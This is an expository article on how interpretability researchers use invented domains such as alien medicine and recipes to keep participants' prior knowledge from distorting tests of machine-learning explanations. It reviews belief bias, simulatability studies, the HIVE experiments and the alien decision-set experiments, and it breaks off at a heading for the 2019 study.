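# Invented domains as a control for prior knowledge in tests of explanations

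## What is being tested, and where invented domains come from

An invented domain is a made-up subject, with its own facts and rules, in which no participant can have experience. Researchers use invented domains to test whether an explanation of a machine's decision helps people, because in a familiar subject people can often answer without the explanation. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, asked participants about alien medicine. The screen shows an alien's symptoms, the rules a machine supposedly uses to treat that alien, the drugs the machine recommends, and a glossary that sorts the drugs into classes. The participant has to say whether the recommended drugs are appropriate. A doctor should have no advantage, since the drugs do not exist and every alien has its own rules.

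If the test used a human patient and real drugs instead of an alien and invented ones, the score would be hard to interpret. A participant who answered correctly could have followed the rules or remembered what a doctor once prescribed for a sore throat. Prior knowledge means everything a participant knows or believes about the subject before the test, and false beliefs can interfere too. Someone with a mistaken idea about antibiotics may follow the rules correctly and still reject the answer they lead to.

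### Forms of explanation

The machine in such a test is, or stands for, a model: a program that has learned from data to turn inputs (here symptoms) into outputs (here drugs). An explanation is information that a person receives about why the model produced an output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, considered a formal definition still elusive. Experimenters instead use particular forms of explanation, and the later experiments mainly use the following ones.

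A decision set is a list of independent if-then rules. Narayanan and colleagues give an example about an alien's meals. Under one rule, the alien is sad on a rainy weekend. Under another, a sad alien eats either spices or vegetables with candy. To use the list, a reader finds the rule whose condition holds and takes its result, which may in turn meet the condition of another rule. If it rains at the weekend, the alien is sad, so it may eat spices. Conditions and results can be longer, provided they are in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "ands" such as "weekend and raining, or Monday and snowing". Sadness in this example is a cognitive chunk, an intermediate concept that the rules define from the inputs and then use. The term comes from the psychology of memory, where a chunk is a group of items that a person holds in mind as one. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are much easier to remember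 as CIA, FBI and NSA.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on the output. For the alien on its rainy weekend, the numbers might be 0.5 for the rain, 0.5 for the weekend and 0 for the temperature. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have given a different output, such as that the machine would not have recommended spices if the day had been dry.

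These forms of explanation carry different information. One common way to compute an attribution, the Shapley value, starts from a baseline (a dry weekday, say), switches the inputs on one at a time, and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. Suppose the alien is sad if it is a weekend *and* raining. On a rainy weekend, whichever input is switched on second changes the result, so each gets 0.5. If the alien is instead sad when it is a weekend *or* raining, whichever input is switched on first changes the result, and each again gets 0.5. The attributions are identical, but on a dry weekend the alien is cheerful under the first rule and sad under the second. A participant who has only the attribution can't work out what a dry weekend would do, but one who has the decision set can, as can one whose counterfactual explanation happens to mention the rain. Which explanation performs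 best in an experiment therefore depends a good deal on what the experimenter asks participants to do with it.

### Tasks

In a simulation task, the participant sees the input and the explanation and predicts the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation and add that the right answer is whatever the model would produce, whether or not the model is right about the world. Participants who know something about medicine, for example, may answer about the patient instead of the model. This resembles belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable.

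In a verification task, the participant sees an input, an explanation and a proposed output, and says whether the output agrees with the other two. In the example of the alien's rainy weekend, a dish of spices agrees with them, but a bowl of rice does not. Narayanan and colleagues chose verification as the simplest case. They compare it to a salesperson checking that a recommended product fits what the customer likes.

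In a counterfactual task, the participant says whether the answer would change if one input changed, for example whether the machine would still recommend spices if the rain stopped. Both of the papers just cited describe a harder variant, in which the participant has to find the change. Narayanan and colleagues accept any change that alters the output, while Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for one that produces a particular desired output. The yes-or-no task and the harder variant are not interchangeable as measures, because a participant who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time if the experimenter has balanced the answers, but a lucky guess is much less likely when the participant has to search through the rules for a change.

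Counterfactual tasks are easy to confuse with counterfactual explanations, and one experiment can use both. A counterfactual explanation tells participants about a change that would alter the outcome, while a counterfactual task asks them to judge the effect of a change. If an experimenter gives participants the sentence about the dry day and then asks them about the dry day, the score measures whether they read and understood the sentence.

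Narayanan and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic tasks, which participants can do using the explanation alone, from extrinsic tasks, which also require facts about the environment. Verification and counterfactual reasoning are intrinsic. Spotting when a system is about to make a mistake is extrinsic, because recognising a mistake requires some independent idea of the truth. The researchers concede that extrinsic tasks are the ones that ultimately matter. But a fair extrinsic test needs participants who share similar knowledge and assumptions about the environment, and people recruited from the general public do not when the subject is medicine or food. In an invented domain, the experimenter supplies the facts, so everyone at least starts with the same ones. The alien questions are intrinsic, so in principle they should not need an invented domain, but the researchers used one anyway to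 stop participants' medical knowledge and tastes in food from affecting their answers.

### Levels of evaluation

The value of a score on any of these tasks depends on how closely the test resembles real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations on this basis in 2017. They wrote that researchers at the time either showed that a system was useful in some application or declared a class of models interpretable and then optimised within that class. Both approaches, they said, relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

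In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task with the system's help. This gives the most direct evidence, but it is also the hardest to get. For a system meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the experimenter has doctors use it to diagnose patients and checks whether they catch more errors. A shortened version of the task still qualifies if experts carry it out. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a baseline that measures how much explanations written by other people help on the same task.

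Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but gives them a simplified task that tries to preserve the essence of the application. The participants can be lay people, which makes experiments cheaper and allows larger samples. It suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure, because the experimenter can control everything else in an abstract task, including its complexity.

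Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs that a model uses. This measurement is only as good as the human experiments that support the choice of property. Hardly anyone will doubt that a decision tree with 5,000 nodes is harder to follow than one with five, an example that Narayanan and colleagues use, but experiments are needed to find the size at which readers begin to fail.

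Tests in invented domains are always human-grounded. The alien-medicine questions cannot become an application-grounded test because no clinician treats aliens. They can still copy the structure of a real decision, in which a clinician receives a suggested treatment and wants to know the reason for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem which factors a simplified task has to retain. They also hypothesize that a user's experience affects which cognitive chunks the user already has. If so, results from an invented domain, where everyone is a novice, may not hold for experts, who may cope easily with explanations that defeat novices.

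### Nonsense syllables

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before there were models to explain. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus wanted to measure how people learn and forget. Poetry and prose were unsuitable material because they varied irregularly in ways that disturbed the measurements. A passage might be narrative or reflective, funny or sad; a line would stick because it was beautiful; associations would "dart here and there". So he made about 2,300 syllables by putting a vowel sound between two consonants in every way he could, mixed them, and drew them at random to form series of different lengths. Using himself as the subject, he read each series aloud at a fixed rate of 150 beats per minute until he could recite it from the first syllable without hesitation, and recorded how long that took.

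Syllables were attractive partly because they lacked meaning, and partly because they yield an endless supply of new series of any length. A poem cannot be cut in half without damaging its sense, and no two poems are quite comparable. Invented domains have the same practical advantage as syllables. Narayanan and colleagues could put a new alien with new rules into every question, and could lengthen the rules as much as they liked.

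Ebbinghaus acknowledged the shortcomings of the syllables he had invented. Some series were much harder to learn than others, to a degree he found "almost incomprehensible". When he learned some cantos of Byron's *Don Juan* for comparison, his measurements varied no more than they did for nonsense that took about as long to learn. He attributed the unevenness to his native language, which predisposed him to certain combinations of letters. This predisposition is a form of residual knowledge, meaning prior knowledge that still influences answers even though the material is invented.

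Later psychologists measured how much meaning nonsense syllables carry. In 1928 J. A. Glaze asked students whether each syllable in a set meant anything to them, and called the proportion who said yes its "association value". The proportions varied between syllables. In 1952 C. E. Noble instead counted the associated words a person could write down in 60 seconds, and found that people learned lists of syllables with more associations faster. Syllables that roughly follow English spelling score higher with English speakers. Because these ratings are collected separately from the memory experiment, an experimenter can gather them beforehand and choose syllables with similar scores. Someone designing a test about invented alien drugs could do the same by asking a separate group of people what each made-up name brings to mind.

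Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, published a more radical complaint in 1932. According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, Bartlett held that an experimenter can never fully remove meaning from material a person has to respond to, and that trying to do so produces artificial conditions with little bearing on everyday life. Remembering normally draws on previous experience, takes place among other people and engages the person's interests. Bartlett thought that Ebbinghaus, by trying to remove these features, had lost what he set out to study and was left with "a perfectly automatic attitude of repetition in the learner". Kihlstrom quotes this phrase in *Memory Research*, but grants that Ebbinghaus did, to some extent, show that experiments could be used to study the higher mental functions.

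Bartlett also doubted that keeping the material constant keeps the conditions constant, since people's moods and attitudes still vary. He noticed that people tend to become more analytic and more anxious about detail when they enter a laboratory. An older experiment by Külpe and Bryan, which Wagoner also describes, supports this doubt. They showed people nonsense syllables that varied in colour, letters and arrangement, and told them to remember one of these aspects. People remembered it easily and were oblivious to the rest, so even with nonsense, what they took in depended on what they were trying to do.

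Ebbinghaus had already answered part of Bartlett's objection. He pointed out that physicists also study abstractions from nature, such as freely falling bodies and frictionless machines, and work up to the complicated case by combining many artificial ones. This reply works if the process under study survives the simplification. Checking a recommendation against a list of rules probably survives, since a person can do that with any vocabulary, but weighing a machine's advice against twenty years of practice does not, because the experimenter has removed that experience. Bartlett's objection therefore applies much more strongly to some tests of explanations than to others.

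Psychologists nevertheless kept using made-up material. In later experiments on category learning and causal reasoning, they used invented diseases and creatures, which restored much of the meaning that Ebbinghaus had removed. Participants know what a disease is and that diseases have symptoms, and lack only the facts about the invented one. The same is true when the patient is an alien with a sore throat.

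## How prior knowledge distorts the score of an explanation

Suppose a researcher tests an explanation using real diseases and drugs, giving it to half of the participants and comparing the scores of the two halves. Prior knowledge can distort the comparison in four ways. Participants may answer from what they already know, without using the explanation. They may give the answer that is true in the world when the question is about the model. They may accept an explanation because its conclusion is believable. Some may also know much more than others, which adds noise to the scores of both groups.

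### Answering without the explanation

An explanation can't raise the score of someone who already knows the answer. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates how much this matters. Each question has two possible answers. A participant knows the right one with probability *k*. A participant who doesn't know it uses the explanation correctly with probability *e*, and otherwise guesses and is right half the time.

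Without the explanation, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. With the explanation, it is *k* + (1 − *k*)(*e* + (1 − *e*)/2). Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain:

gain = (1 − *k*)*e*/2

Suppose *e* is 0.6. If participants know nothing about the subject (*k* = 0), the explanation raises the score from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points. If they already know 70% of the answers (*k* = 0.7), it raises the score from 85% to 94%, a gain of only 9 points. The explanation looks mediocre in the familiar subject, even though people who need it use it correctly 60% of the time in both cases. Prior knowledge also shrinks the differences between explanations. An explanation with *e* = 0.4 would score 10 points lower than this one in the unfamiliar subject, but only 3 points lower in the familiar one.

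Smaller gains are also harder to detect. The number of participants needed is roughly proportional to the sum of the two scores' variances, *p*(1 − *p*) for each, divided by the square of the gain. This is 0.41/0.09, or 4.6, when *k* = 0, and 0.184/0.0081, or 22.7, when *k* = 0.7. The test in the familiar subject therefore needs about five times as many people. If each person answers one question, an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level requires about 180 people per group instead of 36.

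The illustration assumes that participants' prior beliefs are true, that both groups know equally much, that people who know an answer ignore the explanation, and that the explanation never misleads anyone. It also assumes that *e* doesn't depend on *k*. In practice, the questions people can't answer from prior knowledge are probably the harder ones, which would make the gain even smaller. False beliefs lower scores more than ignorance does, because someone who is confidently wrong scores nothing on a question that a guesser gets right half the time.

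A poor explanation can pass a test that people can easily answer from what they already know. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) showed participants explanations of two models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and asked which model would perform better. The explanations highlighted the words that most influenced each model's answer, as identified by one of two feature attribution methods, gradients or integrated gradients. When one model was good and the other absurd, participants chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the weaker model was only about 20 points worse on the usual accuracy measure, they still chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is no better than chance. The researchers interpret this to mean that people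 can spot an absurd model from their own idea of a sensible answer, but need analysis to tell two fairly sensible models apart. The first comparison was also easier because the models differed more, so belief may not account for the whole drop.

### Answering for the world instead of the model

In a simulation task, participants predict the model's output, so those who know the truth and answer with it are marked wrong whenever the model errs. In the illustration with *k* = 0.7, only the 30% who don't know the truth can answer correctly in these cases. Half of them get the model's output right without the explanation and 80% with it, so the score rises from 15% to 24%. The gain is still 9 points, but 24% is far below chance, and a researcher who had tested only people with the explanation might conclude that it had confused them.

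Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, ran a two-choice test much like this one. They used 89 photographs, 30 of which a model had classified correctly. For each photograph, participants had to say which of two labels the model had chosen, one of which was always the true label. The 41 participants who saw no explanation picked the true label on 73% of trials, although the model had picked it for only 34% of the photographs. It is reasonable to guess that an image classifier chose the true label, unless you know that the researchers selected mostly photographs it got wrong.

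Another 46 participants also saw a heatmap, a feature attribution that highlights the regions of an image that most influenced the output. Heatmaps raised participants' agreement with the model by about 14 points on photographs it had misclassified, but agreement fell by about 3 points on those it had classified correctly. The illustration wrongly predicts the same gain in both cases. Some people who knew the true label probably looked at the heatmap anyway, noticed that it highlighted an odd region, and changed their answer.

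Yang and colleagues also proposed that people read a heatmap using Bayes' rule. In their account, people start with the odds they would give each label without an explanation, then multiply those odds by how much better the heatmap fits one label than the other. To measure the fit, the researchers asked other participants to outline the regions that mattered for each label, and compared the outlines with the heatmap. One of their examples used the labels "toaster" and "quill". Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts at 4 to 1 in favour of toaster, and that the heatmap is 12 times likelier if the model chose quill. The odds become 3 to 1 in favour of quill, a probability of 75%. Someone who started with no preference would reach 92% from the same heatmap. Across the photographs, the account's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with how often participants agreed with the model.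 If the account is right, prior knowledge affects the score twice, through what people expect before they see the heatmap and through what they think a heatmap for each label should look like.

People asked to predict a model's answer can give the true answer instead, even after they have seen the model answer differently. For a simulation task, González and colleagues trained a model to find the last word of each question in the passage and return its first occurrence as the answer. Asked when a name was "first recorded", the model would answer "recorded" instead of giving a date. Participants saw the model's answer after each question, and the researchers discarded each participant's first 15 questions as practice. Without explanations, participants gave the true answer 48% of the time and the model's answer 16% of the time. They gave the model's answer 69% of the time with gradient explanations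 and 58% with integrated gradients.

For a good model on ordinary questions, the order was reversed, with integrated gradients scoring 84% and gradients 79%. A researcher who had tested only the good model would have recommended integrated gradients. González and colleagues attribute the reversal to participants' beliefs, which help them predict a good model but not an absurd one. But the two models also work differently, and gradients may suit the last-word rule better. An experiment that kept the same model and changed only participants' familiarity with the subject would separate the two possibilities.

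### Believable conclusions

A verification task has the form of a logical argument, in which the rules and the patient's symptoms are the premises and the recommended drug is the conclusion. It is therefore open to belief bias. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) measured the strength of this bias.

They used arguments with two premises, and made each conclusion believable or unbelievable by swapping its terms. For example, if no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, then some addictive things are not cigarettes. This argument is valid and its conclusion is believable. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps the argument valid but gives it the unbelievable conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive. They also used invalid arguments with both kinds of conclusion. If no addictive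 things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette. The conclusion is still true, and people tend to accept it.

Students with no experience of such problems had to say whether each conclusion followed, on the assumption that the premises were true. They accepted the following proportions:

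| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. Logic affected their answers when the conclusion was unbelievable, but fewer than half accepted the valid arguments. Most of the arguments were embedded in short news-like passages, so in the second experiment Evans and colleagues gave one group the premises without a passage, and the bias remained. In the third, they rewrote the instructions to stress twice that students should answer yes only if the conclusion followed logically. Two-thirds still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Better instructions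 are therefore unlikely to remove the bias from a test of explanations.

The bias makes a verification score depend on which outputs the experimenter chooses. In the first experiment, students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when they conflicted. If the same rates held for rules about medicine, a test in which 80% of the recommendations were either plausible and correct or implausible and incorrect would give a score of 79%. If that proportion were 20%, the same participants would score 40% with the same form of explanation. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested 157 people and found that they were slower as well as less accurate when validity and believability conflicted. Response time is a common measure of how hard an explanation is to use, so unbelievable outputs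 could make an explanation look more complicated than it is.

It is less clear why logic matters more when the conclusion is unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two main explanations. The first is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe it. The second is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so they feel free to go by belief when an invalid conclusion is compatible with the premises. If the first is right, a participant in a test of explanations who finds a recommended drug sensible may never read the rules. If the second is right, the bias should be weaker in a verification task, because there the rules usually determine whether an output is allowed.

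Studies of AI explanations from 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence. Most discuss confirmation bias, the broader tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes the risk for people who use AI to diagnose themselves. Advice that agrees with their first idea can make them surer of it even when other diagnoses remain plausible, and they may discount advice that disagrees. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), participants often reported using explanations to confirm what they already thought, though others reported reconsidering their position after reading critically. These self-reports can't establish how often either happened.

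Other researchers found little effect of prior knowledge or beliefs. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with an AI system's help, and their familiarity with the claims made no difference to the results. But familiarity is a weak measure of belief, since someone can hear a claim many times without deciding whether it is true. Participants could also open two documents of evidence for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. Most participants therefore had the same facts, as they would in an invented domain, which may have reduced the influence of what they already knew.

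In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), political leanings also had little effect on how people classified news articles. Participants tended to follow the AI, and explanations made them more confident even when its answer differed from the reference label. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI on questions of opinion rose from 50%, which the researchers had set in advance, to 65% after they read its response. So people do not always defend their prior beliefs. A persuasive explanation can change their minds, but they may still not have checked anything.

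### Unequal knowledge

Even if prior knowledge affected every participant's answers in the same way, differences in how much they know would still make the result less precise. Suppose that half of the potential participants know 20% of the answers and half know 80%, with *e* at 0.6 as before. Without the explanation they score 60% and 90%. With it they score 84% and 96%, an average gain of 15 points. The two kinds of people therefore differ by 30 points without the explanation, twice the effect that the researcher wants to measure.

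Random assignment evens out prior knowledge between groups in a large sample but not in a small one. With 20 people in each group, chance could easily put 12 of the well-informed people in one and 8 in the other. The measured gain would then be about 11 points if the group without explanations had more of them, and about 19 if the group with explanations did. Asking each person more questions does not help, because the groups still contain different numbers of well-informed people.

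### Controls that keep a real domain

Researchers can control for some of this without inventing a subject, most obviously by measuring how well people do without the explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) did this with 32 students, who predicted the outputs of two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the simulation task, students first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. Comparing each student's two scores removes much of the noise from unequal knowledge. The explanations covered only the studied examples, so they could not give away the answers for the new inputs.

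Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs, so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A student who always gave the true answer would score 50%. In the illustration with *k* = 0.7, balancing lowers the score without the explanation from 85% to 50%, and the score with it from 94% to 59%. The baseline is now the same as for people who know nothing, but the gain is still 9 points, compared with 30 for them. Balancing and a no-explanation baseline prevent prior knowledge from being counted as understanding, but they can't show how much the explanation would have helped people who lacked that knowledge.

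Before they saw explanations, students in the experiment averaged 63% on the reviews and 71% on the income records. The researchers tested five kinds of explanation on each, and only one of the ten combinations gave a clear gain. LIME, a feature attribution, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points. On the reviews, the changes ranged from −2 to +4 points, with margins of error between about 9 and 13 points, so a real gain of 9 points could have gone undetected. Students always saw the explanations in the second round, so some of any improvement could be due to practice.

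Balancing the model's right and wrong answers controls for prior knowledge only if people who rely on that knowledge fail to predict the model's mistakes. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that this condition can fail when language models take the test in place of people. They gave the language models a task description and the names of the possible classes, but no examples or explanations. On several datasets, the language models matched the tested model on more than 70% of inputs, although the tested model was right on only half. Perfect knowledge of the true answers would have given a score of 50%, so the language models must have shared at least 40% of the tested model's mistakes. Explicitly telling them to simulate the tested model generally lowered their scores. People may also share some of a model's mistakes, for instance when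 a film review is sarcastic.

Another control is to record what participants believe before they see any advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a first choice and then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. When the first choice was wrong and the suggestion right, those with experience of AI switched 47% of the time and those without it 51%. When the suggestion was wrong, the two groups overrelied on it by switching 32% and 40% of the time, respectively. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design to measure confirmation bias in pathology. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image on their own and then again with AI assistance, half the time under time pressure.

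This design shows whose mind the advice changed, which a comparison of final scores can't. But people may stick to an answer just because they have already given it. Evans and colleagues criticised earlier work for a related problem, that participants judged both the validity and the believability of the same arguments in one session, so one judgement could influence the other. They had other people rate believability instead, but those ratings describe the average person, not the participant who gives a particular answer. Asking for a first answer also leaves little to analyse when people know the subject well. In the illustration with *k* = 0.7, an explanation can correct only the 15% of first answers that are wrong.

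Researchers can also recruit novices. This works for subjects that most people know nothing about, but people already have beliefs about familiar subjects such as illness, food and films, and a lay person's beliefs about medicine are more likely than a doctor's to be false. Novices also can't show how an expert would use the explanation. The last common control is to hide the labels, which makes it hard for participants to use what they know about the subject.

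### Hiding the labels: the HIVE experiments

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell a model's correct classifications of photographs from its incorrect ones. A participant who sees a photograph of a sparrow labelled "pelican" does not need an explanation to know that the label is wrong. The researchers therefore used photographs of 200 bird species, which people who are not bird experts find hard to tell apart, and hid the names of the classes that the model had predicted. They also ran some of the tests on photographs of everyday objects, where hiding the names mattered more because participants would otherwise have recognised the right one at once.

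Nineteen studies, each with 50 participants, evaluated four kinds of explanation. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match regions of the photograph to prototypes, which are small patches of the photographs the model learned from. ProtoTree also arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one, so a guesser would be right 25% of the time. These were the results for birds:

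| Explanation | Correct predictions that participants believed | Incorrect predictions that participants believed | Right choice among four, when the model was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% |

Participants believed most predictions, including most of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the participants did not know what the model had predicted, so they can hardly have had a prior belief for the explanation to confirm. They may have been inclined to say yes. The distinction task avoids this problem because participants must choose one of four options. They did better than chance with all four kinds of explanation when the model was correct. When it was wrong, they found the true class only 26% of the time with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet.

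With the two heatmap methods, participants also had to say which of the four classes the model had predicted, a simulation task. For birds that the model had misclassified, they succeeded 54% of the time with GradCAM and 30% with BagNet. The BagNet result is surprising because that model always chooses the class with the most strongly coloured heatmap, so participants only had to find that heatmap. They saw no class names, so their knowledge of birds can't explain the failure. The heatmaps probably looked too much alike, as the researchers suggest.

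Hiding the labels creates its own problems. Kim and colleagues had no group without explanations, because someone who sees neither names nor explanations has nothing to go on. They compared the scores with chance instead, which is fair only if participants bring no other useful knowledge to the task. But participants can still see the photograph and know roughly where the bird is, so they might choose the heatmap that covers it most neatly without learning anything about the model. Similarly, when the researchers told participants the true class of each everyday object, accuracy on correct predictions fell slightly, from 51% to 49% with GradCAM and from 38% to 35% with BagNet, possibly because participants then favoured heatmaps that fitted the named object.

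Explanations can also reveal the hidden labels. Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, then tested a deliberately useless explanation that only gave the name of each class, such as "surgeon". Language models scored higher with it than with any of the real concept-based explanations tested, because once they knew the names they could solve the task from prior knowledge. Removing the names from the explanation would not be enough, since a word like "teeth" suggests that the class is "dentist". People could make the same inference. A related method disguises the names of a model's inputs instead of its outputs, and it has the same weakness if participants can work out what the inputs are.

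Hiding labels also makes a test less like the situation it is meant to represent. A doctor who receives a recommendation sees the name of the drug. In an invented domain the name can stay on the screen, because it tells participants almost nothing. What they already know no longer limits the gain from an explanation, and there is no real-world answer they could give instead of the model's. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, say they invented the alien recipes and medicines to control for outside knowledge in this way. They were also concerned about assumptions unrelated to facts, such as how risky a decision feels, which can differ between people even on the same task.

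González and colleagues also recommend fictitious domains for tests with text. For a question-answering model, an experimenter could write passages about an imaginary world that differs enough from the real one that a participant who ignores the passage would answer incorrectly. They add that this will not suit every task.

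## The alien recipe and alien medicine experiments

A program that learns a decision set from data can keep it simple by using fewer rules, shorter rules, or rules that overlap less. Each restriction may make the model less accurate, so designers want only the ones that help people follow the rules. Earlier research gave little guidance on which ones help. One study, about housing prices, found longer models harder to simulate, while others found that larger models could be easier to interpret. The studies used different models, tasks and subjects, and any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

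The alien experiments varied one kind of complexity at a time and kept everything else the same, including, as far as possible, what participants knew. Narayanan and colleagues ran the first set in 2018. Much the same team ran a larger set later that year and presented it in the conference paper *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Their technical report describes the design in more detail.

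### What each part of the design does

Because the questions are about aliens, participants can't rely on their own tastes or medical knowledge, and they have no reason to object to odd rules. In one recipe question from 2018, coughing means that it is windy, and on a windy weekend the alien eats fruit and grains. Participants recognize the foods, which are ordinary ones such as rice, but don't know when an alien would want them.

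Participants can also form beliefs during the test. If every question were about the same alien, someone who had learned that it eats grains when calm might answer the next question from memory. Using a different alien for each question gives participants a reason not to rely on what they learned earlier. In the 2019 study, Lage and colleagues used each decision set three times, once for each task, but shuffled the words so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

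The on-screen dictionary controls for differences in general knowledge. For example, it lists bagels, rice and pasta as grains, so a participant who thinks of a bagel as bread can check how it is classified. Without the dictionary, some wrong answers would come from disagreements about food categories, and the experimenter could not distinguish these from failures to follow the rules.

The invented drug names in the medicine story keep participants from using knowledge of real drugs. However, participants already know that rice is a grain but not what class an invented drug belongs to, so they would have to consult the dictionary more often in the medicine story. To compensate, the researchers gave each drug the first letter of its class, so the antibiotics are Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin. This only approximately matches the food story, because participants have to notice the pattern before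 it helps them. The class names are also real words, and people have beliefs about what antibiotics are for.

The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand. Rules learned from real records would contain real regularities, some of which participants could guess. Handwritten rules need not contain any, and the experimenter can add a line to them without changing anything else. The disadvantage is that the machine learning system in the story does not exist, so its rules describe its behaviour completely and exactly, whereas an explanation of a real model is often only an approximation.

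Each recipe question has a medical counterpart with the same logical structure, in which symptoms replace settings such as "weekend" and drugs replace foods. If people did worse on one version, the rules could not be the reason. The versions differ mainly in framing. A bad meal is merely unpleasant, but the wrong drug could be fatal, and people might read an explanation differently when more seems to be at stake.

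Some smaller precautions guarded against participants using general beliefs about tests. The correct answer to half of the yes-or-no questions was yes, so assuming that most recommendations are right (or wrong) would not help. Each recommendation in a verification question matched half of the lines in the decision set, which prevented participants from rejecting a food just because the rules hardly mentioned it. No verification question depended on whether "or" allows both alternatives at once.

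The design does not control for familiarity with logical notation. One of the published examples contains the condition "calm or nodding and sunny", without brackets. A programmer will probably read this as "calm, or else nodding and sunny", the intended meaning. Someone else may read it as "sunny, and either calm or nodding", and wrongly conclude that the rule does not apply to a calm alien in the rain.

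### One trial in three tasks

The following constructed trial is shorter than most of the real ones but works in the same way. The participant sees three observations about an alien: it is the weekend, it is snowing, and the alien is laughing. The rules are:

- snowing and weekend → calm
- calm and laughing → grains or dairy
- raining → spices

In the simulation task, the participant chooses foods that will satisfy the alien. Since it is snowing at the weekend, the first rule makes the alien calm. The alien is also laughing, so the second rule gives grains or dairy. The third rule does not apply. The dictionary lists rice as a grain, so rice is a correct answer. So is anything from the dairy list, because the researchers accepted any combination of correct categories.

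In the verification task, the screen also shows a recommendation, rice, and the participant says whether it will satisfy the alien. The participant can work through the rules as before, look up rice, and compare it with the result to find that the answer is yes.

In the counterfactual task, the participant sees the same recommendation and must say whether the alien's satisfaction with the rice would change if "snowing" were replaced with "raining". The rice satisfies the alien before the change. After it, the first rule no longer applies, so nothing makes the alien calm and the second rule doesn't apply either. The third rule now applies and gives spices. Rice is not a spice, so the alien would no longer be satisfied, and the correct answer is yes.

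A participant who works this way carries out two verifications and compares the results. The final answer is right if both verifications are right, and also if both are wrong, because the two mistakes cancel. Someone who gets 90% of single verifications right, with independent errors, would get 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of counterfactual questions right. Accuracy should therefore fall somewhat even if people find hypothetical changes no harder to think about than actual conditions.

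In the same trial, "calm" is what the researchers called an explicit cognitive chunk, because the first rule defines it and the second uses its name. To make the chunk implicit, the experimenter deletes the first rule and rewrites the second as "snowing and weekend and laughing → grains or dairy". The alien eats the same meals, but the list is one line shorter.

### The 2018 study

Narayanan and colleagues tested only verification. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and assigned 100 to each of six experiments (three kinds of complexity in each of the two stories). Participants answered 10 or 12 questions each. The analysis covers the 452 who did well enough on the practice questions.

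Each additional line in the decision set added 3.8 seconds to the response time in the recipe story and 3.3 seconds in the medicine story. Each additional chunk added 8.4 and 4.6 seconds, respectively. People responded 15.3 seconds faster in the recipe story and 11.8 seconds faster in the medicine story when chunks were left implicit, although the researchers had expected them to be faster when chunks had names. Each repetition of the input conditions added a little over 2 seconds in both stories, but only the recipe result remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run many tests.

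In the medicine story, accuracy fell as the decision sets got longer and rose as they contained more chunks, and both effects remained significant after the correction. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that complexity sometimes overloads people and sometimes makes them slow down and think more carefully. They treated response time as the more informative measure because most other effects on accuracy were not significant.

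### The 2019 study

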